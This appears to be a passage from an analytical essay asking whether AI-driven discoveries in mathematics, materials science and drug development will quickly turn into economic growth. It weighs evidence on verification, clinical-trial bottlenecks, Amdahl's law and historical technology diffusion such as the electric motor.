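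OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on about 9% of them. The model's success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

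Most of the results were still candidates when they appeared. About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a Lean proof, though *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, puts the share at about a third. A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet checked this for the collection.

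Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. But the withdrawals show how one error can invalidate several results in a large batch. Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of a famous problem from 1900. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

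Experts have since praised some of the work highly and complained about the rest. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing region. The proof has a Lean version whose formal statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for it to differ from the original problem. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the result would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

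Other assessments are less favourable. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. In the same article, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI rubbish that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite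 problems.

The praise and the complaints can both be right, because a proof can be correct and important but so badly explained that nobody learns from it. In Jones's terms, AI has taken over the task of finding proofs faster than the tasks of explaining them and fitting them into the rest of mathematics.

AI is also taking over the checking of proofs. In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal code in 11 days. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's researchers could do the same in 30 hours. Axiom Math, an AI startup, has formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. The company says it found 96 errors, all minor and fixable. If this continues, the share of OpenAI's results without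 a formal proof will shrink, and checking correctness will stop being the main bottleneck in mathematics.

Checking a proof's logic by computer doesn't show whether the result is new or whether it properly cites earlier work. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder explained in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had instead found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. OpenAI published ten much stronger results in August 2026, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

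A proof may also have no practical use. Leech and colleagues judge that the zeta result has no practical value. It would make some algorithms certain to give the right answer, but slightly less certain versions already run fast. Pure mathematics has sometimes turned out to have important uses decades later, but that doesn't support a forecast of economic change within years.

For premise 3, mathematics shows that better AI can lead to many verified discoveries outside AI research in a short time. It doesn't show that broad capability is keeping up, because Cunningham and colleagues would expect rapid progress in fields like mathematics even if broad capability lagged. Fields where results are hard to check provide a more demanding test, but there is much less evidence from them.

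### Materials

A program can estimate in hours whether a proposed crystal would be stable. Making the crystal and confirming its structure takes days or weeks of laboratory work, and finding a use for it can take years.

The best-known claims date from 2023, when *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Laboratories had already made 736 of the stable structures independently, which supports GNoME's predictions but also means that those laboratories hadn't needed GNoME. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. GNoME had produced millions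 of candidates but very few ideas of the kind that premise 3 requires.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to automate the next step, synthesis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, it argued, the lab had probably made a known compound. The predicted compounds had two kinds of metal atom arranged in a regular pattern, whereas the known compounds have the same atoms mixed at random. The A-Lab's automated analysis was not good enough to tell the two apart.

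The same problem came up in 2025, when Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, a system that designs materials with requested properties. They asked it for a material with a particular stiffness, and a laboratory made one of its proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, whose measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the material was identical to a compound first reported in 1972, which was also in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the proposal was not a discovery, though it might still have been useful.

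These systems are older and more specialised than today's leading models, so their failures don't set a limit on what AI can do in materials science. Jones still counts GNoME among the tools that look potentially transformative in their fields. But the disputes show that after the machines had quickly produced candidates and, in the A-Lab, samples, human experts took months to work out whether any of them were new.

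*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a now-discredited paper by a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes when they used AI. Supporters of the fast view had cited it as evidence that AI speeds up discovery. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's removal from the public server where it had appeared. The paper's figures no longer support the fast view, but their unreliability doesn't support the slow view either, because it doesn't show that the effect is small.

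### Biology

Biologists usually have to test an idea in living cells or animals, and each test can take weeks or longer. Jones lists some of the steps in designing a cancer drug. Researchers may have to identify the mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure of the protein involved and how the cell modifies it, and find a compound that blocks the protein with few side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system whose developers won a Nobel Prize, made one of these steps enormously faster by predicting protein structures. Jones argues that this alone has not sped up drug design very much.

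A recent case shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution even to a single discovery. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, reported the company's announcement in September. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and some of them become tools for medicine or industry. But a research group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

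Both accounts could be true, since Claude could have helped with the discovery even if people did most of the work. The important question for premise 3 is how much time Claude saved. The saving was small if the group was about to reach the same conclusion, and large if Claude saw something in the findings that the researchers would have missed for years. Neither the announcement nor the group's objection settles this, and even a large saving would apply only to the last part of a project that had already taken four years.

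Dario Amodei's forecast for biology and medicine amounts to a tenfold speed-up. In Jones's harmonic-mean case, AI can't achieve that, however intelligent it is, unless it takes over slightly more than half of the research tasks that people now do. If biologists spend more than half their effort on work that nobody can do on a computer, the forecast would require robots that can do laboratory work, or simulations accurate enough to replace many experiments.

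## From a discovery to a technology that works

Suppose a folder of a thousand correct designs arrives tomorrow, half for drugs and half for machines. Each drug would be safe and effective, and each machine would work as designed. Premise 3 would then be true for the whole folder, and only development and diffusion would remain.

After one year, people could be using some of the machines. A factory could start making a better pump seal within months if it already had the tools and materials. A machine that needed a new alloy, a new assembly line or a safety certificate would probably still be a prototype. Nobody would be taking the drugs outside a trial. Chemists would first have to work out how to make each compound in large quantities, and toxicologists would have to test it in animals.

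After five years, most of the simpler machines could be on sale. A few drugs might have reached patients, mainly ones that treat deadly diseases and show a benefit within months. After fifteen years, patients could be taking most of the drugs that companies had chosen to test early. How soon they got the rest would depend on how many trials hospitals could run. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*, so the folder's five hundred drugs are more than six years' worth. They might take less time than that, because none of them would fail. Regulators approve only around 12% of ordinary drug candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

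Much of the delay comes from the need for proof. The designs are correct, but nobody knows that yet, and doctors would be wrong to trust about seven in eight ordinary untested candidates. If the folder's first hundred drugs all succeeded, regulators would have good reason to accept smaller trials for the others. A reliable source of designs could therefore shorten testing, but only after enough of its designs had been tested at the old speed.

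### Speeding up one stage

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole process is:

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, 4 for discovery and 8 for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 8.4 years, which makes the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast.

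| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Discovery takes no time | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Trials and approval twice as fast | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Discovery ten times and trials twice as fast | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |

Halving the time for trials and approval saves as much time as making discovery instantaneous. But investors in AI drug discovery, who put in $8.4 billion in 2025, mostly fund tasks such as designing molecules, according to a McKinsey report that KSL cites.

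AI helps slightly less under recent figures than in this example. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that researchers usually take three to five years to get from a biological target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) to a candidate ready for formal safety testing. Clinical development then took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), which runs trials and sells data about them. If discovery takes 4 years and the rest takes 10, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 14 years to 10.4.

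Watching patients in trials takes up only part of those ten years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients and takes up to two years. Phase III compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Even at their longest, the three phases add up to only about seven years. The rest of a typical programme must consist of things like extra trials, gaps between trials and the regulator's review.

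Some of this time looks avoidable. The IQVIA Institute found that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025. In *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), an IQVIA executive blames the gaps on late decisions and poor preparation. He also reports that the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. AI might help, for example by preparing the next trial before the last one ends. But Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in Axios's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory documents, not with negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and finding patients at each of them.

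### More drugs from the same trials

AI could also raise the number of new drugs without shortening trials, by supplying candidates that fail less often. The FDA gives typical pass rates of 70% for Phase I, 33% for Phase II and 25–30% for Phase III. The table uses 30% for Phase III and shows what happens to 100 drugs that start trials.

| Pass rates | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III | Pass Phase III |
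|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70 | 23 | 7 |
| Phase I rises to 90% | 90 | 30 | 9 |
| Phase II doubles to 66% | 70 | 46 | 14 |
| Phase III doubles to 60% | 70 | 23 | 14 |

These rates imply fewer approvals than the 12% that KSL reports, but the comparison between the rows doesn't depend on the exact level.

Doubling the pass rate in either Phase II or Phase III doubles the number of successful drugs. But doubling it in Phase II also doubles the number of Phase III trials, which are the largest, so the gain disappears if hospitals can't run more of them. Doubling it in Phase III needs no extra trials. Screening out failures before they enter trials would be even more useful.

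Some early evidence suggests that AI can do this. Stanford researchers used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 past trials in less than a week, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. Some drugs acted on genes that switch on and off sharply and are active mainly in particular types of cell. These drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets. A gain of that size across all candidates would raise a 12% approval rate to about 18%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since this is a correlation in old data and many diseases may not have such a target.

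Other companies simulate whole trials. KSL describes BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up that shared predictions for several large trials before the results came out and has been right about five of the six with results so far. It correctly predicted that a muscular dystrophy drug would fail, a failure that erased $30 billion of Novartis's market value, but wrongly predicted that a Novartis heart drug would succeed. Guessing by coin toss would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is promising but proves little.

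### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the first analysis of results, found that 80–90% of drugs from companies built around AI passed Phase I. The rate for other drugs is 40–65% according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024), but the FDA puts it at 70%, which would make the advantage much smaller. In Phase II, about 40% of the AI-discovered drugs succeeded, similar to the usual rate.

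The difference between the phases makes sense. Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug, and Jayatunga and colleagues concluded that AI is good at finding molecules with the properties a drug needs. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and even a perfectly designed molecule fails if its target doesn't affect the disease.

Results from 2026 follow the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares drug programmes at small companies that used AI with programmes at similar companies that didn't. In Phase I, the AI group's success rate was 75%, well above the other group's. In Phase II, the two groups had about the same success rate. Roland points out that if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would have failed in Phase II. If the other companies' Phase I rate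 is 40–65%, AI would get between 15% and 90% more drugs through both phases, which is a worthwhile gain but far less than a tenfold one.

Even this gain is uncertain. Roland says the sample is small, and industry-wide success rates haven't changed. Most of the AI programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew about. Drugs for known targets may be more likely to succeed, which would explain some of the advantage.

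PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a better result for Phase II, with 45% of drugs from AI-based companies advancing against 29% across the industry. But IQVIA's comparison is fairer because it matches companies by size. The samples are also very small. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. Four successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

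The best test so far of AI doing the whole job of discovery is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is often fatal. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* urges caution about this figure because it comes from the industry.

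Results from Insilico's Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after treatment than before, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Patients can notice an improvement of about 80 millilitres, so the effect would matter if it is real. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

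Rentosertib has reached the slow part of development. In September 2026, Insilico began giving it to patients in a Phase III trial, which will treat 320 people for 52 weeks each at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial should run until the end of 2029. AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years in discovery, and this trial alone will take more than three. Since each patient takes the drug for only one year, much of the remaining time will probably be spent finding patients, and adding hospitals could shorten that search.

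Other AI-discovered drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion's drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working (Fortune, 2025).

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. But the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. A melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck has also succeeded in a late-stage trial. AI chooses which features of each patient's tumour the vaccine targets. Primack and Rychlewski describe this as making decisions for individual patients rather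 than developing a new drug.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in a leading journal, calls the evidence that AI has helped patients "disappointingly limited". One of its authors argues in the Timmerman Report that AlphaFold succeeded in a field whose data suited AI unusually well, and that the data on most questions about whether a drug will help a patient are much poorer. Insilico's chief scientist, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. That is a fair defence, because drugs now in Phase III began with AI systems that are now several years old. Today's results therefore don't show how good the candidates from current systems are, and it will take years to find out.

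### The COVID-19 vaccines

The mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 are the strongest evidence against the view that discoveries are slow to become working technologies. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled on a vaccine design about two days later. The first volunteer received it in March. Britain and the United States authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech in December, about eleven months after the sequence was published. By Amdahl's law, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days, or less than 1% of the time. But people also sped up the rest of the process without powerful AI, finishing in less than a year what usually takes about ten.

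Companies, regulators and governments sped up the vaccines mostly by removing waiting time. Companies overlapped phases they would normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Governments paid for or ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could start early. Tens of thousands of people volunteered within months.

Other steps took as long as ever. Volunteers needed two doses three or four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second. The companies also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants, and its main result came from 170 infections, 162 of them in the placebo group. The result was clear because the vaccine was about 95% effective and the virus was spreading fast. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed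 far more time or far more people.

The two-day design also depended on decades of earlier work. Researchers had found how to alter mRNA so that it didn't set off a harmful immune reaction, and how to carry it into cells inside tiny droplets of fat. Others had studied related coronaviruses and learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Eleven months was therefore the time it took to adapt a nearly finished technology to a new virus. A completely new kind of drug would also have had to go through the earlier stages.

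The case is strong evidence that biology doesn't require development to take ten years, but weaker evidence that many drugs could be developed this fast at once. If each of the folder's five hundred drugs needed a trial of 30,000 people, companies would have to find 15 million volunteers. Many of the drugs would also treat diseases that progress slowly, and a trial of a drug to prevent dementia can't accumulate 170 cases in a few months. Governments accepted enormous costs to end an emergency and might not do so for an ordinary drug.

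### Whether growth is short of ideas

In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the economists Goldschlag and Ozimek argue more broadly that a large increase in ideas might disappoint. They start with the puzzle that US productivity growth was weak between 1980 and 2020, even though the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled.

One explanation is that ideas have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that it now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. If this explanation is right, millions of AI researchers would provide the additional research the economy needs.

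Goldschlag and Ozimek prefer another explanation, based on a study that Goldschlag wrote with Teresa Fort and others. The study followed US companies for more than four decades and examined separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. It found that companies now get, if anything, more ideas for each dollar of research, and that ideas help a company grow about as much as they used to. But the part of growth that all companies share, whatever their ideas, fell. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several possible causes, including regulation, an ageing population and the slower spread of ideas between companies. They conclude that more ideas alone may not produce a boom, because barriers elsewhere in the economy would remain.

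However, the study's second finding also helps the fast view. Suppose a company grows by 5% a year, with 2 points coming from its ideas and 3 from general conditions. If worsening conditions contribute only 1 point, growth falls to 3%. But if AI then triples the contribution from ideas, growth rises to 7%. Worsening conditions lower growth without cancelling the benefit of new ideas. Goldschlag and Ozimek accept that ideas from AI might still increase growth.

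There are better reasons to doubt that the past relationship would hold if ideas arrived much faster. A company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which adds much less to the economy than to the company. The study also measures ideas partly by patents, and companies presumably do most of their research on things they can build and sell. If ideas arrived ten times as fast, companies might not have the engineers, factories or trial capacity to develop them all. So implementation may become the main limit on growth even if it hasn't been so far.

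### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei agrees that factors other than intelligence limit what it can achieve, but he expects those limits to weaken. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory equipment. He then asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people would achieve with more intelligence if nothing else changed. An air force with too few planes gains little from extra pilots, and a field of science may gain little from extra intelligence if it is short of something else.

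He lists five things that can run short. He treats some as fixed and expects a powerful AI to eventually get around others.

| Limit | Example | How far intelligence can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems are unpredictable | Very little in chaotic systems, more in biology with better tools |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Partly, by replacing some slow experiments, but a minimum time remains |
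| Lack of data | Particle physicists need more results from accelerators | Largely, by building new instruments |
| Human constraints | Trial rules and people's habits | Partly, by improving the trial system or reducing the need for trials |

In biology, Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, drives more than half of all progress. He believes that more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. As evidence, he notes that a few researchers make many of them, often on small budgets, and that some could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that AI could bring 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments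 must follow others.

This also answers the usual argument from Amdahl's law. The biologist Ran Blekhman makes that argument in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. He calculates that if reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times as fast saves less than 5% of the time. Amodei replies to such arguments that he means an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods. Such an AI would speed up many stages and might remove some.

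Amodei's evidence is mostly about invention, though, and his own example of CRISPR shows how long development can take. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be used to edit genes, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. If a powerful AI had discovered this use of CRISPR in 1990, patients would have benefited much earlier, but they might still have waited a decade after that for a treatment.

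He also argues that trials could be faster. Many are slow, he says, because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is indeed inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug that works three times as well needs only a ninth as many. He cites the COVID vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve and could have taken two. He thinks medicine could still change radically within 5 to 10 years if a drug took about a year from start to finish and companies tested many at once.

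But however well a drug works, researchers need to test it on about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. They also still have to wait for a slow disease to progress. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes AI will build laboratory models or simulations good enough to replace some human testing. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, has said that good models exist for atoms and proteins but not for patients.

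The trial results so far don't show AI producing the exceptionally effective drugs that Amodei's argument depends on. But the drugs tested came from AI systems much weaker than the one he imagines, so the results are only weak evidence against him. His argument would have better support if a series of AI-designed drugs had benefits so large that small trials could prove them.

People can also shorten delays by spending money and reorganising work. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal laboratory, got its experiments approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman attributes the speed to the laboratory rather than to AI. But AI gives companies a reason to invest in faster laboratories, which are more useful when many good designs are waiting to be tested. Regulators have a similar reason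 to act, and KSL reports that US health officials have announced plans to speed up trials.

Amodei's forecast therefore combines a claim about knowledge, which could come true even if trials stayed as slow as they are now, with a claim about treatments, which requires trials to become about ten times as fast. If AI made a century's worth of discoveries over the next decade but clinical development still took ten years, patients would get the first new treatments only as the decade ended.

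## From a working technology to widespread use

A finished product changes the economy only when people use it. Suppose one of the machines in the folder of designs has passed its safety tests and gone on sale. Some firms will buy it at once, and others will wait until their old machines wear out. A few will buy it but gain little because they haven't reorganised the work around it. Economists therefore distinguish when a technology arrives in a firm or country from how intensively people there use it. The fast view depends on both early arrival and heavy use.

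### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They distinguish methods, products and use, which advance at different speeds. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan identified a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

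| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Capable systems can still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users must learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

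Benchmark scores measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is different from the work lawyers do each day.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. One exception was a complex model from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

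The main reply from the fast side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that such examples cover only the most cautious users and an outdated kind of AI. Doctors can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to install anything, and in one study 76% had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys can't be measuring the same behaviour, but both concern AI as an adviser. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, so neither figure shows how soon hospitals will let AI make it.

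Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations must change before they gain much from AI. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so each firm has to learn by trial and error how AI fits its work. Firms also keep data private, which prevents them from learning from one another.

Slow adoption then slows the improvement of the products themselves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed harder driving and harder driving produced better data, but this took two decades because they had to show that the cars were safe at each step before taking the next. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so AI that learned as efficiently as people wouldn't need so much data. Developers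 would still have to show that the cars were safe, though, and that takes a great many miles because serious accidents are rare.

### What they have added since

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, stressing the difference between deployment and diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the model's effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

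OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches thinking on and off automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that AI companies must do the patient work of building products. It also supports the view that AI breakthroughs would quickly transform the economy, because it shows that a company can sometimes get around people's habits with a single update.

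They add that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software has already delivered the easy gains. The remaining bottlenecks tend to be legal or institutional. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. They think recursive self-improvement wouldn't remove such obstacles, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself recursively.

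*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by proponents of the "normal technology" view and three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. Both also agree that if companies deploy such systems within a decade, the results will not be normal.

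This moves much of the dispute back to the earlier premises. The three forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Anyone who expects strong AGI soon can therefore accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about how today's AI spreads.

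### The electric motor

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and factories began using electric motors soon afterwards. David (1990) reports that in 1899 motors still provided less than 5% of the capacity that drove machinery in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) puts the share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

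These figures fit the S-shaped curve that economists often use to describe diffusion. A technology spreads slowly while it has few users, quickly in the middle, and slowly again once only the reluctant remain. In the simplest version, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage each year. If motors went from 5% in 1899 to 50% in 1920, that ratio grew by about 15% a year. At the same rate, motors would reach 78% in 1929, which is the figure Devine found for that year.

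Most factory owners gained little from electricity at first. A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the shafts, the belts and the awkward layout they required. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This required new skills and new factory buildings, and managers had to learn by experiment how to run them.

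The productivity gain came late but quickly. David and Wright, in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, estimate that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. At those rates, productivity rose by at most about a third in the first thirty years and by more than 60% in the next ten.

Electrification supports the view that new technologies take a long time to affect the economy, but it also shows that a general-purpose technology can pay off within a decade once factories are ready for it. Manufacturers were also adopting mass production, so electrification was not the only cause of the boom. Some of the delay came from building power stations and wires, and there is no equivalent delay for a chatbot that runs on a phone people already own.

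### How adoption lags have shortened

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies faster.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including several recent ones, and estimated an average lag of 41 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The table shows some of their estimates, which don't include the further time before most people use the technology.

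| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Liver transplants | 1963 | 19 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so one invented a century later arrives in about a third of the time. In advanced economies, the lag shrinks by 0.7% a year, which halves it over a century.

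Some of this trend may come from how researchers have to measure it. A technology invented in 2009 can't yet have a lag of 40 years, so any country that gets it very late is missing from the average. The 4G figure also measures how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

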